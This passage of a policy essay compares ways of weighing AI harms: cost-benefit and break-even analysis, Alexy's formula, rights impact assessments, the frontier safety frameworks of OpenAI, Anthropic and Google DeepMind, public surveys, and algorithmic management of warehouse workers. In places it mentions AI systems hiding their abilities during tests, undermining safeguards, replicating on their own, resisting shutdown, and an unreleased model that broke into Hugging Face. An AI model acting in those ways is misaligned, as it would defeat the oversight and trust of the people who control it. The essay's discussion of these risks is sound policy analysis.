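Break-even analysis gives these effects more influence. The analyst calculates how much a benefit with no dollar estimate would have to be worth for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. If the audits had no other benefits, avoiding a wrongful rejection would have to be worth $10,000 ($200 million divided by 20,000), and officials would have to decide whether it is. In 2010 the US Department of Justice used this method for a requirement to make toilets more accessible to wheelchair users. The measured costs exceeded the measured benefits, but the department adopted the requirement after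 calculating that it would break even if disabled people valued the added safety, independence and dignity at about five cents a visit.

NHTSA made a similar judgment in 2014, when it required rear-view cameras in new cars. It expected the rule to prevent 13 to 15 deaths a year at a cost of at least $546 million. Preventing 15 deaths was worth about $137 million at the value of a statistical life (VSL) used at the time, and the benefits were still below the cost when the agency added injuries and damage to cars. It adopted the rule anyway, partly because many of the victims were small children and the driver was often a parent. Officials in effect gave these deaths a higher weight than the VSL, but did not state that weight.

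An agency can also stop publishing a number. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty in its estimates. It continued to count companies' costs in dollars. When only the costs have a dollar total, stricter pollution limits look worse even though the expected number of deaths hasn't changed.

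An earlier proposal would have ranked AI uses without dollar values. In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory published a framework to help American regulators identify the most consequential uses of AI. Each regulator would score each kind of harm from 1 to 5 and choose how much weight to give it. This makes sense for agencies with different responsibilities, such as an aviation regulator and a civil rights agency. However, the scores do not show which use the government as a whole should address first.

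### Alexy's weight formula

European courts already have a way to compare rights without putting a price on them. When a measure restricts a right, they apply a proportionality test, asking whether the measure achieves a legitimate aim, whether a less harmful measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the right. Claudio Novelli and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), propose using this test to assess AI systems under the Act. They argue that the Act's categories depend too heavily on the field in which a system is used. They would instead assess particular scenarios, based on the hazard, who is exposed, how vulnerable they are, and what protection is in place.

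For the last step of the test, Novelli and colleagues use a formula from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I1 × A1 × R1) / (I2 × A2 × R2)

The top line concerns the right that a measure restricts, and the bottom line concerns the right or interest that it serves. I1 is how severely the measure interferes with the first right, and I2 is how severely the second right or interest would suffer without the measure. A is the abstract weight of each, meaning its importance apart from the case, and R is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy gives I and A the values 1, 2 or 4, for light, moderate and serious. R is 1 if the evidence is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false. The measure is disproportionate if W is above 1 and justified if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature.

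Suppose an employer wants to use a hiring screen that may disadvantage older applicants. The interference with their right to equal treatment is serious (4), and the evidence for it is plausible (1/2). Without the screen, the employer's freedom to run its business would suffer lightly (1), since recruiters would have to read more CVs, and this is certain (1). Both rights have the same abstract weight, so A cancels out:

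W = (4 × 1/2) / (1 × 1) = 2

The employer should not use the screen. But if the evidence of bias were only "not evidently false", W would fall to 1, a stalemate, even though the applicants would suffer just as much if the bias were real. Weak evidence therefore counts against whoever is claiming harm. This is a serious problem with hiring tools, because the employer and the software company, not the applicants, usually hold the data that could prove discrimination.

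The ranking also depends on how the steps are numbered. Alexy uses 1, 2 and 4, so a serious interference with a right of light abstract weight (4 × 1) ties with a moderate interference with a right of moderate weight (2 × 2). If he had used 1, 2 and 3, the products would be 3 and 4, and there would be no tie. Likelihood and severity ratings in risk matrices have the same problem. Alexy argues that the numbers only illustrate the structure of a legal argument, and that a judge still has to give reasons for calling an interference light or serious. This defence works in court, where the losing side can read the reasons and appeal, but it works less well if a company fills in the numbers privately and keeps only the result.

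### A separate score for each right

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the Italian legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero proposes a method for the assessment that the Act requires some organisations to carry out before they use a high-risk system. The method scores the risk to each right separately, without merging the scores into an overall score. For each right, the assessor estimates likelihood from the probability of harm and the share of people exposed to it, and severity from how grave the harm would be and how much effort it would take to overcome. A table combines likelihood and severity into a level of risk for that right, from low to very high.

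Mantelero rejects combining the scores for different rights into one cumulative index. Each right has its own legal protection, so a low risk to one can't compensate for a high risk to another. An average could hide the problem the assessment is supposed to find. If a hiring screen scores 4 out of 4 for discrimination and 1 each for privacy, freedom of expression and access to education, its average is 1.75, which looks low. With separate scores, the employer can see that it has to deal with the discrimination.

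His method still weights factors within each right, because its tables set how much a harm's gravity counts relative to how hard the harm is to reverse. Like risk matrices, the tables also combine ratings that are only ranks. If an organisation finds a very high risk to both privacy and equal treatment but can afford to fix only one this year, the method gives no guidance on which to choose.

The EU postponed the duty to carry out these assessments, along with some other duties, until December 2027. It will apply mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys an AI tool to screen job applicants won't have to carry one out.

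## How AI developers choose which dangers to track

The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, but the developers had been drawing up their own lists since 2023. They publish these lists in frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers a company tests its models for and what it does when a model becomes capable of causing one. METR, the research group that introduced the idea, lists twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks are voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

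OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use threshold rules instead of weighted sums.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Harm that counts | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "The most severe potential harms", such as threats to human existence | Severe harm |
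| Dangers tracked | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Known and novel biological and chemical weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Effect of crossing a threshold | Safeguards before release or, at the top level, during development | Stronger protections and a public account of the risk | A safety case that the company's own governance body must approve |

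### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger becomes a "tracked category" only if it passes five tests:

1. **Plausible.** There is a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
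4. **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Unlike in a weighted sum, a danger that is plausible, severe, new and irreversible still drops out if OpenAI can't measure it.

The severity test also implies an exchange rate between casualties and economic damage. If "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, one person killed or gravely injured counts the same as $100 million in damage, about seven times the US Department of Transportation's figure for a death. OpenAI may not have intended the two numbers as a ratio, and its test doesn't add the two kinds of harm together. A danger whose worst plausible case killed 1,500 people and cost $150 billion would therefore fall below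 both thresholds. A danger that killed 2,000 people and did no economic damage would qualify, although at that exchange rate the first is one and a half times as bad.

Three categories met OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five other dangers into "research categories", which it studies but has not set separate thresholds for. These dangers are that an AI could act for long periods without human direction, hide its abilities during tests, survive and replicate independently, undermine safeguards, or help make nuclear or radiological weapons.

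Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can create a threat from start to finish without human intervention. A model at High needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified good enough safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders makes recommendations, which senior management can reject.

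OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, it had classed the model as Critical and was describing the safeguards for its release.

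The top threshold therefore slowed OpenAI down but did not rule out a release. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress.

### Thresholds without a death toll

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic risk", a term the company uses in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The policy gives no numerical threshold, but a footnote on novel biological and chemical weapons requires consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A new pathogen that could kill 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's severity threshold but fall far below Anthropic's.

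Anthropic's policy has no list of tests like OpenAI's. Instead, Anthropic has to explain how it chose the threats it assessed, and it does so in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. The policy sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the category in which OpenAI declared its first Critical model.

OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds even for dangers they both track. OpenAI counts self-improvement as Critical if AI can do all AI research by itself at a superhuman level, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely. If computing power and better algorithms together previously produced a ninefold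 gain each year, doubling the pace would produce about an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress would happen in one.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. These statements are compatible, but they show that the result can depend heavily on whether a company applies a threshold to one model or to its research as a whole.

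Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as logging all critical AI development activity and getting an outside expert to review its reports, but it doesn't automatically commit the company to stopping. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in its February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections.

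In other cases, Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer decide whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. A large enough benefit can therefore offset a risk, as in a weighted sum, although nobody has written down the weights. Anthropic publishes its reasoning but doesn't specify, for example, how much faster medical research would have to become to justify a higher chance of a pandemic.

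Google DeepMind builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the company must make a safety case before a general release, arguing that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

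### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked persuasion. A model would have reached Critical if its content could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, along with the "low" and "medium" levels for all dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and some, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

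OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion from the dangers it tracks. The risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI said it would continue to address them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of influence operations.

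It is difficult to show that persuasion meets the severity test, because its harms are hard to measure in deaths or money. If AI-written propaganda changed the result of an election, the result itself would kill nobody, and economists have no accepted way to price the loss. The new government might later do something with measurable harm, such as starting a war, but the model would be only one of many causes.

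In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agrees that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 and got a recommendation to restore persuasion, at least as a research category. The suggestion is a good one, though a chatbot's answer is weak evidence for it. OpenAI created research categories for dangers that fail one or more of the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm, so failing the tests doesn't explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of those categories too.

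Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, which applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2025) described the new framework as an evidence-based way to stay ahead of emerging risks. A representative told Axios that the company had also developed a new set of tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

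The main disagreement seems to be over how much a company can learn before release. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as an ability that researchers can measure in experiments, much as they measure whether a model can find security flaws. OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use a model after release, which makes sense if the harm depends mostly on who uses it and how far they can spread the results. OpenAI's category was also broader, covering persuasion in general, whereas Google DeepMind's covers only the contexts the company identifies as high-stakes. Choosing those contexts is therefore a way of setting weights.

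The law has since led OpenAI to put manipulation back on one of its lists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the EU's Code, includes harmful manipulation and gives election interference as an example. The framework sorts models into three tiers for each of the other risks but has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The company has to address manipulation but has not said how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI would withhold it.

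Monitoring is a reasonable answer to a propaganda network that operates for years, since OpenAI can close its accounts. It works less well just before a vote, because closing the accounts won't change the result if investigators find the network a month after the election. Some manipulation may therefore be irremediable under OpenAI's fifth test.

### Harms that never reach the threshold

Suppose software that sets the pace of warehouse work gives a million people a minor wrist injury. The US Department of Transportation counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, so by that measure the injuries are together as bad as 3,000 deaths. An attack that killed 3,000 people would pass OpenAI's severity test, but the wrist injuries would not, because none of them is grave and their total dollar value, about $41 billion, is too low.

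With five million injuries, the total would be about $205 billion, which might pass. But the injuries would fail the fifth test, because they build up gradually and employers could slow the software down. They might also fail the fourth, since warehouses could injure people by setting too fast a pace long before 2021. Neither problem depends on the number of injured workers, so their injuries have a weight of zero in this framework.

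The legal threshold in OpenAI's governance framework is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It covers many more disasters, but the harm has to come from a single incident, so a million separate wrist injuries still wouldn't meet it.

The severity test also largely ignores probability. "Plausible" requires a causal path but no minimum likelihood. A danger with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing 5,000 people can therefore qualify, although its expected toll is five deaths a year, while one that is certain to kill 900 people every year, a few at a time, can't. This preference is defensible if very large disasters do damage that expected deaths leave out, such as overwhelming hospitals or bringing down a government, but it is harder to defend if the only reason is that 5,000 deaths at once attract more attention.

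### Bias, dependence and job loss

OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim their frameworks cover everything that matters. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy, which restricts how customers may use its models, and through its research on societal impacts. OpenAI studies bias and its products' effects on emotional well-being outside the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind uses its framework alongside Google's broader AI Principles.

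Harms such as bias and emotional dependence are not tied to release decisions the way tracked categories are. OpenAI has committed to withholding any model that reaches High in biology until the safeguards are ready. Its framework sets no corresponding level for these other harms. Managers can still delay a model over them, but they haven't told the public in advance what would make them do so.

Usage policies also work poorly against some of these harms. A company can forbid employers from using its model to discriminate, and it can cut off those who do. But someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot may be using it as the company intended, so there is no misuse to punish.

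Job loss is even less connected to release decisions. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published in June, lists youth safety under "Safety" but workforce transition under a separate heading about resilience. Yet job loss might be large enough to count as severe. If AI cost five million people jobs that paid $50,000 a year, they would lose $250 billion in annual wages. Whether that counts as "economic damage", a term OpenAI hasn't defined, depends on whether one subtracts the share of the money that employers and customers would gain. Either way, the losses would probably be too gradual to pass the fifth test.

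### Reasons for a short list

The best argument for a short list is that tests before release are most valuable for harms that nobody can reverse. If a released model discriminates, the company can correct it and courts can compensate at least some of the victims, but a correction comes too late if the model has helped someone start a pandemic. OpenAI also says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If a framework covered every harm, staff might well treat it as paperwork to complete before each launch.

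This argument holds only if other institutions deal with everything else, and not all of them are ready. The EU has postponed its rules for hiring tools, and many people rejected by a biased tool never find out that they have a claim. Harms like these often won't be reversed, even though they could be in principle.

A second objection is that companies track what they can measure. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons supports this. In 2025 it moved them from the tracked list to the research list, partly because no one can fully study their development without classified information. A threshold that nobody can test isn't much use. OpenAI also had other reasons, including how hard it is to get fissile material. But it didn't argue that a nuclear attack would do less harm than the dangers it still tracks, so we can't read the tracked list as a ranking by severity.

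Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind found a way to test for manipulation and OpenAI still hasn't set a threshold for it. Critics also suspect that companies track what they fear for themselves. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks partly because a model could get around the company's safeguards or attack its infrastructure, and it worries about self-improvement because its own oversight could fail. The events of 2026 show that these fears were reasonable. But the people who choose which dangers to track are more exposed to models that attack their servers than to models that reject job applicants. OpenAI says it may consult academics, technical experts, industry bodies and the US government when it assesses dangers, but it doesn't mention workers or the people its customers' systems assess.

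### Where safety effort goes

Outsiders have little evidence of how companies divide their safety budgets between harms. The most concrete figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the model activity it covers. The monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. This large expense goes entirely towards dangers close to the tracked list, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for its work on bias or well-being.

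Page counts are a cruder measure. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misaligned models begins on page 17 and runs for more than sixty pages, with separate arguments about what models can hide, how they might cause harm and whether monitoring would catch them. A report on catastrophic risk would be expected to concentrate on such questions, so the chapter's length shows how much work follows from listing a danger more than it shows what the company neglects.

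The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

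## How workers and the public rank AI harms

Companies choose which dangers to track largely without asking the people whom AI systems manage, assess or replace. Psychologists have studied how the public compares hazards since the 1970s. They have found that people consider not only the expected number of deaths but also whether anyone chose the risk and whether anyone can control it. Newer surveys and experiments cover AI, and a few measure how much of one thing people would give up to get another.

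### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the best-known of these studies in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, students and fifteen risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies. League members and students put nuclear power first, while the experts put it 20th and motor vehicles first. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths from each hazard. Lay people also knew roughly which hazards killed more people, but their ratings followed other characteristics of the hazards.

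These characteristics fell into two groups. People dread a hazard if it seems involuntary, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it hurts. They find it unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. In the weighted sum, the experts put nearly all their weight on deaths, while everyone else also gave weight to dread and, to a lesser extent, unfamiliarity. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically new and hard to control, so we expect the public to rate an AI hazard as riskier than a familiar one that kills as many people.

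The choice between these rankings affects where money goes. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom describes a 1987 exercise in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems. They put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top, while polls from the same period showed that the public worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. The agency's scientific advisers told it to focus on where it could reduce risk most. The agency took this to mean that it might have to spend as much on radon as on cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Following public opinion might not have served workers better, since the experts ranked workplace chemicals so high.

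Experts do not all use the same weights. Some look at the worst possible outcome and others at the average. Bostrom cites research in which life scientists rated nuclear power as riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists rated it as riskier than scientists who worked as business consultants did. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright evaluated the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. They found weaknesses in the early studies, and age, sex and similar factors could explain the differences in later ones. Slovic's contrast is therefore more useful for identifying what people can care about than for describing how every expert thinks.

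### Errors or values?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats many of the public's risk judgments as mistakes. In his view, people overestimate dangers that are easy to picture and forget how improbable they are, so expert agencies should set priorities by cost-benefit analysis. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) replies that disputes about risk are often disputes about how people should live. It concedes that cost-benefit analysis may have the advantage of keeping those divisive arguments out of the law. But *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) argues that cultural values also shape experts' assessments, and that a democracy can't dismiss the public's values as faulty reasoning.

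Both sides can be right about different parts of a judgment. Officials should correct the mistaken belief that plane crashes kill more people than car crashes. But wanting to spend more on risks that people can't refuse, while knowing the figures, is a choice about how to weight risks. One way to tell an error from a choice of weight is to give people the figures and see whether their preferences change. Most surveys about AI don't do this and only ask how worried people are.

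### What people worry about

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2024. One covered 5,410 US adults and was weighted to match the population. The other covered 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom Pew reached mostly through lists of authors and presenters at AI conferences. Pew asked both groups how concerned they were about several possible harms.

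| "Extremely or very concerned" about | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

Bias ranks second of these four harms by the share of experts worried, and job loss ranks last by a wide margin. The last three are nearly tied among the public. A company that consulted only experts could conclude that job loss is a minor concern.

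But the table contains no weights. A respondent can be extremely concerned about all four harms, because concern about one doesn't reduce concern about the others. The answers also mix beliefs with values. The public worries more about job loss partly because it expects more of it. 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. For truck drivers, however, experts were more pessimistic, with 62% expecting fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

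How people expect AI to affect them personally may also influence their answers. Among experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Too few Black or Hispanic experts responded for McClain and colleagues to report their views separately.

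These surveys are now old for such a fast-moving subject. In 2024, only a third of American adults said they had ever used a chatbot. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, about half of whom expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. Neither harm is on the developers' lists of dangers they track.

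### Making people choose

Surveys that force people to choose between options come closer to measuring weights. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries compare pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, and either government or company control, at national or international level. In this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features at random and infer from people's choices how much each feature matters to them.

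In one experiment, respondents chose proposals that favoured safety about 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. The gap was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but smaller among highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs. Such people are more likely to sit on corporate boards and expert panels, so those bodies may put less weight on safety than the public would. The experiment doesn't show which harms respondents had in mind. In the workplace version, some may have chosen safety to prevent injuries and others to protect jobs.

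*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which 1,789 US adults chose between five values for AI, including safety, honesty and autonomy, in all ten possible pairs. Each pair appeared twice, the second time with the options in reverse order. People made the same choice both times in about 79% of cases. When they switched, they had taken about nine seconds longer, which suggests that they found the two options nearly equal and weren't clicking at random.

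The researchers turned each person's consistent choices into weights by counting how often each value won. If a person's choices follow a clear order of preference, the top value wins four of the ten comparisons, the next wins three, and so on, so the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Everyone with a clear order gets these same five numbers, because pairwise choices show the order of people's priorities but not how much of one value they would give up for another. Someone who would sacrifice almost anything for safety gets the same 0.4 as someone who only slightly prefers it, and the value in last place gets zero even if the person cares about it a great deal.

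### Would applicants trade accuracy for a human?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, came closer to measuring how much of one harm people would trade for another, by giving them figures. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each. The systems varied in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which protections they offered. From each pair, the job seekers chose the system they would prefer to have evaluate them.

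| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that applicants choose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI makes suggestions | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides after AI screens applicants | 25.7 points |
| Rejected applicants can get a human re-review | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
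| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 points |

In the first two rows, having a human make the decision has almost the same weight as sparing 20 out of every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. A score that counted only errors would give no weight to having a human decide.

The experiment also tested whether people wanted protections only to correct mistakes. If so, a re-review should matter more when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10%. Its effect hardly changed, and neither did the effects of the option to ask for a human and the bias audit. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of less than five points as negligible, and all three stayed within that limit. The effect of human involvement did not pass this test, but it didn't support the error-correction account either. The results favour Kahan and Slovic's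 view, since people kept their preferences after seeing the error rates. They aren't conclusive, because nobody told the applicants how often a re-review succeeded, and some may have assumed it would catch most mistakes.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading their results as rates of substitution. Treating each percentage point of error as equal to about 1.4 points of choice would imply that a re-review offsets about 11 extra wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants, but the table doesn't establish this. An average effect mixes how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it. It also depends on the range tested, as swing weights do. If the experiment had compared error rates of 30% and 20%, the accuracy row would have shown roughly half the effect, and a human would have looked twice as important as accuracy.

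Job seekers valued audits least, as the bottom row shows, but New York City's law on hiring software requires bias audits and notice to candidates. The law can still be sound, because an audit can reveal discrimination that no single applicant could detect, and applicants thinking about their own case may undervalue a benefit to a whole group. But if the city had taken its weights from applicants, it would probably have started with a right to a human decision.

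### The price of being watched

If an experiment includes money as one of the features, it can estimate the monetary value people place on the others. Lewis (2023), in *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs that differed in pay and working conditions. If someone takes the lower-paid job, its conditions must be worth at least the difference in pay to them. On average, respondents considered having extensive digital surveillance instead of basic weekly monitoring equivalent to a 16% pay cut. They valued the option of remote work at 13% of pay and a union at 3%.

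For a worker earning $50,000, a 16% pay cut is $8,000 a year. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, that is also the value of removing a yearly risk of death of about 6 in 10,000, roughly the rate among American roofers. Most people would probably not choose a roofer's risk of death over a program that tracks their keystrokes. Either hypothetical choices exaggerate how much people dislike surveillance, or wages understate how much people value their lives.

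Lewis's respondents came from the mailing list of an employment centre in Massachusetts, so they don't represent American workers in general. When two jobs differed only in pay, 85% chose the higher wage, which suggests that most but not all were paying attention. As with insurance claims, the price rises with income, because 16% of a high salary is more money than 16% of a low one.

Workers may not have a single weight for surveillance. In *Understanding employee trade-offs in remote work*, Woźniak-Jęchorek, d'Urso and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 627 full-time American workers compared job offers that included monitoring. They conclude that people judge job features together, mainly in relation to pay and remote work. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it subtracts the same amount for monitoring whatever the rest of the job is like.

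People's behavior under AI management can also differ from their stated views of it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which online workers performed equally well under AI and human managers and found them about equally fair, although people surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing managers with AI. In other experiments, people who took instructions from an AI manager felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes a simulated workplace in the video game Minecraft, where an AI or a human set participants' pay after each attempt to make a pickaxe. Participants under the AI accepted lower pay and kept up their effort. This does not show that AI management is harmless, because workers who accept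 lower pay without complaint still lose money.

### Software that manages workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, measuring pace or flagging slow workers. Employers used it long before chatbots. According to *It’s Always a Losing Game* (2024), the data they collect can include workers' biometrics, computer activity and personal information. Equitable Growth (2024) stresses that these systems already affect job quality and workers' rights, while most public debate is about whether AI will take jobs.

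The review in *AI and jobs* links algorithmic management to faster work, more surveillance, insecurity, less autonomy and lower job satisfaction. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouses, notes that algorithmic management also has some benefits, such as making women in gig work feel safer. In the warehouses, software scores workers, and managers use the scores to discipline or dismiss them. Earlier research suggests that such monitoring works best on people who aren't used to stable employment and have few other options. Their wages are also the weakest evidence of the risks they would choose to take.

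The evidence on injuries is strongest for warehouses, though companies dispute it. In December 2024, a report by the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders's labour committee described an internal Amazon study linking faster work to more injuries. Amazon replied that another of its teams had reviewed the analysis and found it invalid. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because injury rates also depend on the layout of a warehouse, the weight of the goods and how carefully managers keep records.

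Official counts include few of these harms. American employers must record a work injury if, for example, it requires time off, lighter duties or treatment beyond first aid. They don't have to record a sore wrist that a worker treats with an ice pack, or a worker's fear of missing a target. Nor do they have to record whether software set the pace of work. Workers' compensation gives insurers a reason to care about injuries, but constant monitoring that injures nobody usually costs them nothing. The EU's AI Act classifies task allocation and monitoring as high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed the rules for them.

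### From injury logs to a law

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, shows how an official count of a harm can help get it addressed. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal used Amazon's injury records to report that the company's warehouses had 7.7 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, nearly double the industry standard. Amazon said it recorded injuries more thoroughly than other companies. Unions campaigned for limits on quotas, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2021.

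Since January 2022, large warehouse employers in California have had to tell workers in writing what their quotas are. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Like the AI Act's bans, these protections apply whatever the gain in productivity. The law sets no limit on parcels per hour, but if a site's injury rate is at least 1.5 times the industry average, the state's labour commissioner must consider an investigation.

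In 2024 the commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million ($100 per violation) for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, mainly failures to give workers written notice of quotas. Amazon denied that it used fixed quotas and appealed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

The California Labor Federation then sponsored a broader bill, SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have covered automated decisions in most kinds of work. Employers would have had to tell workers about these systems and could not have relied solely on software to discipline or fire anyone. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to harmless tools.

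The same governor signed the quota law and vetoed SB 7. SB 7 covered far more employers, which may be enough to explain the veto. But supporters of the quota law could also compare an injury rate with the industry's, while no agency counts how many people lose their jobs because of a score they never saw. Job seekers in Wang's experiment cared a great deal about having a human decide, and SB 7 would have given workers a version of that.

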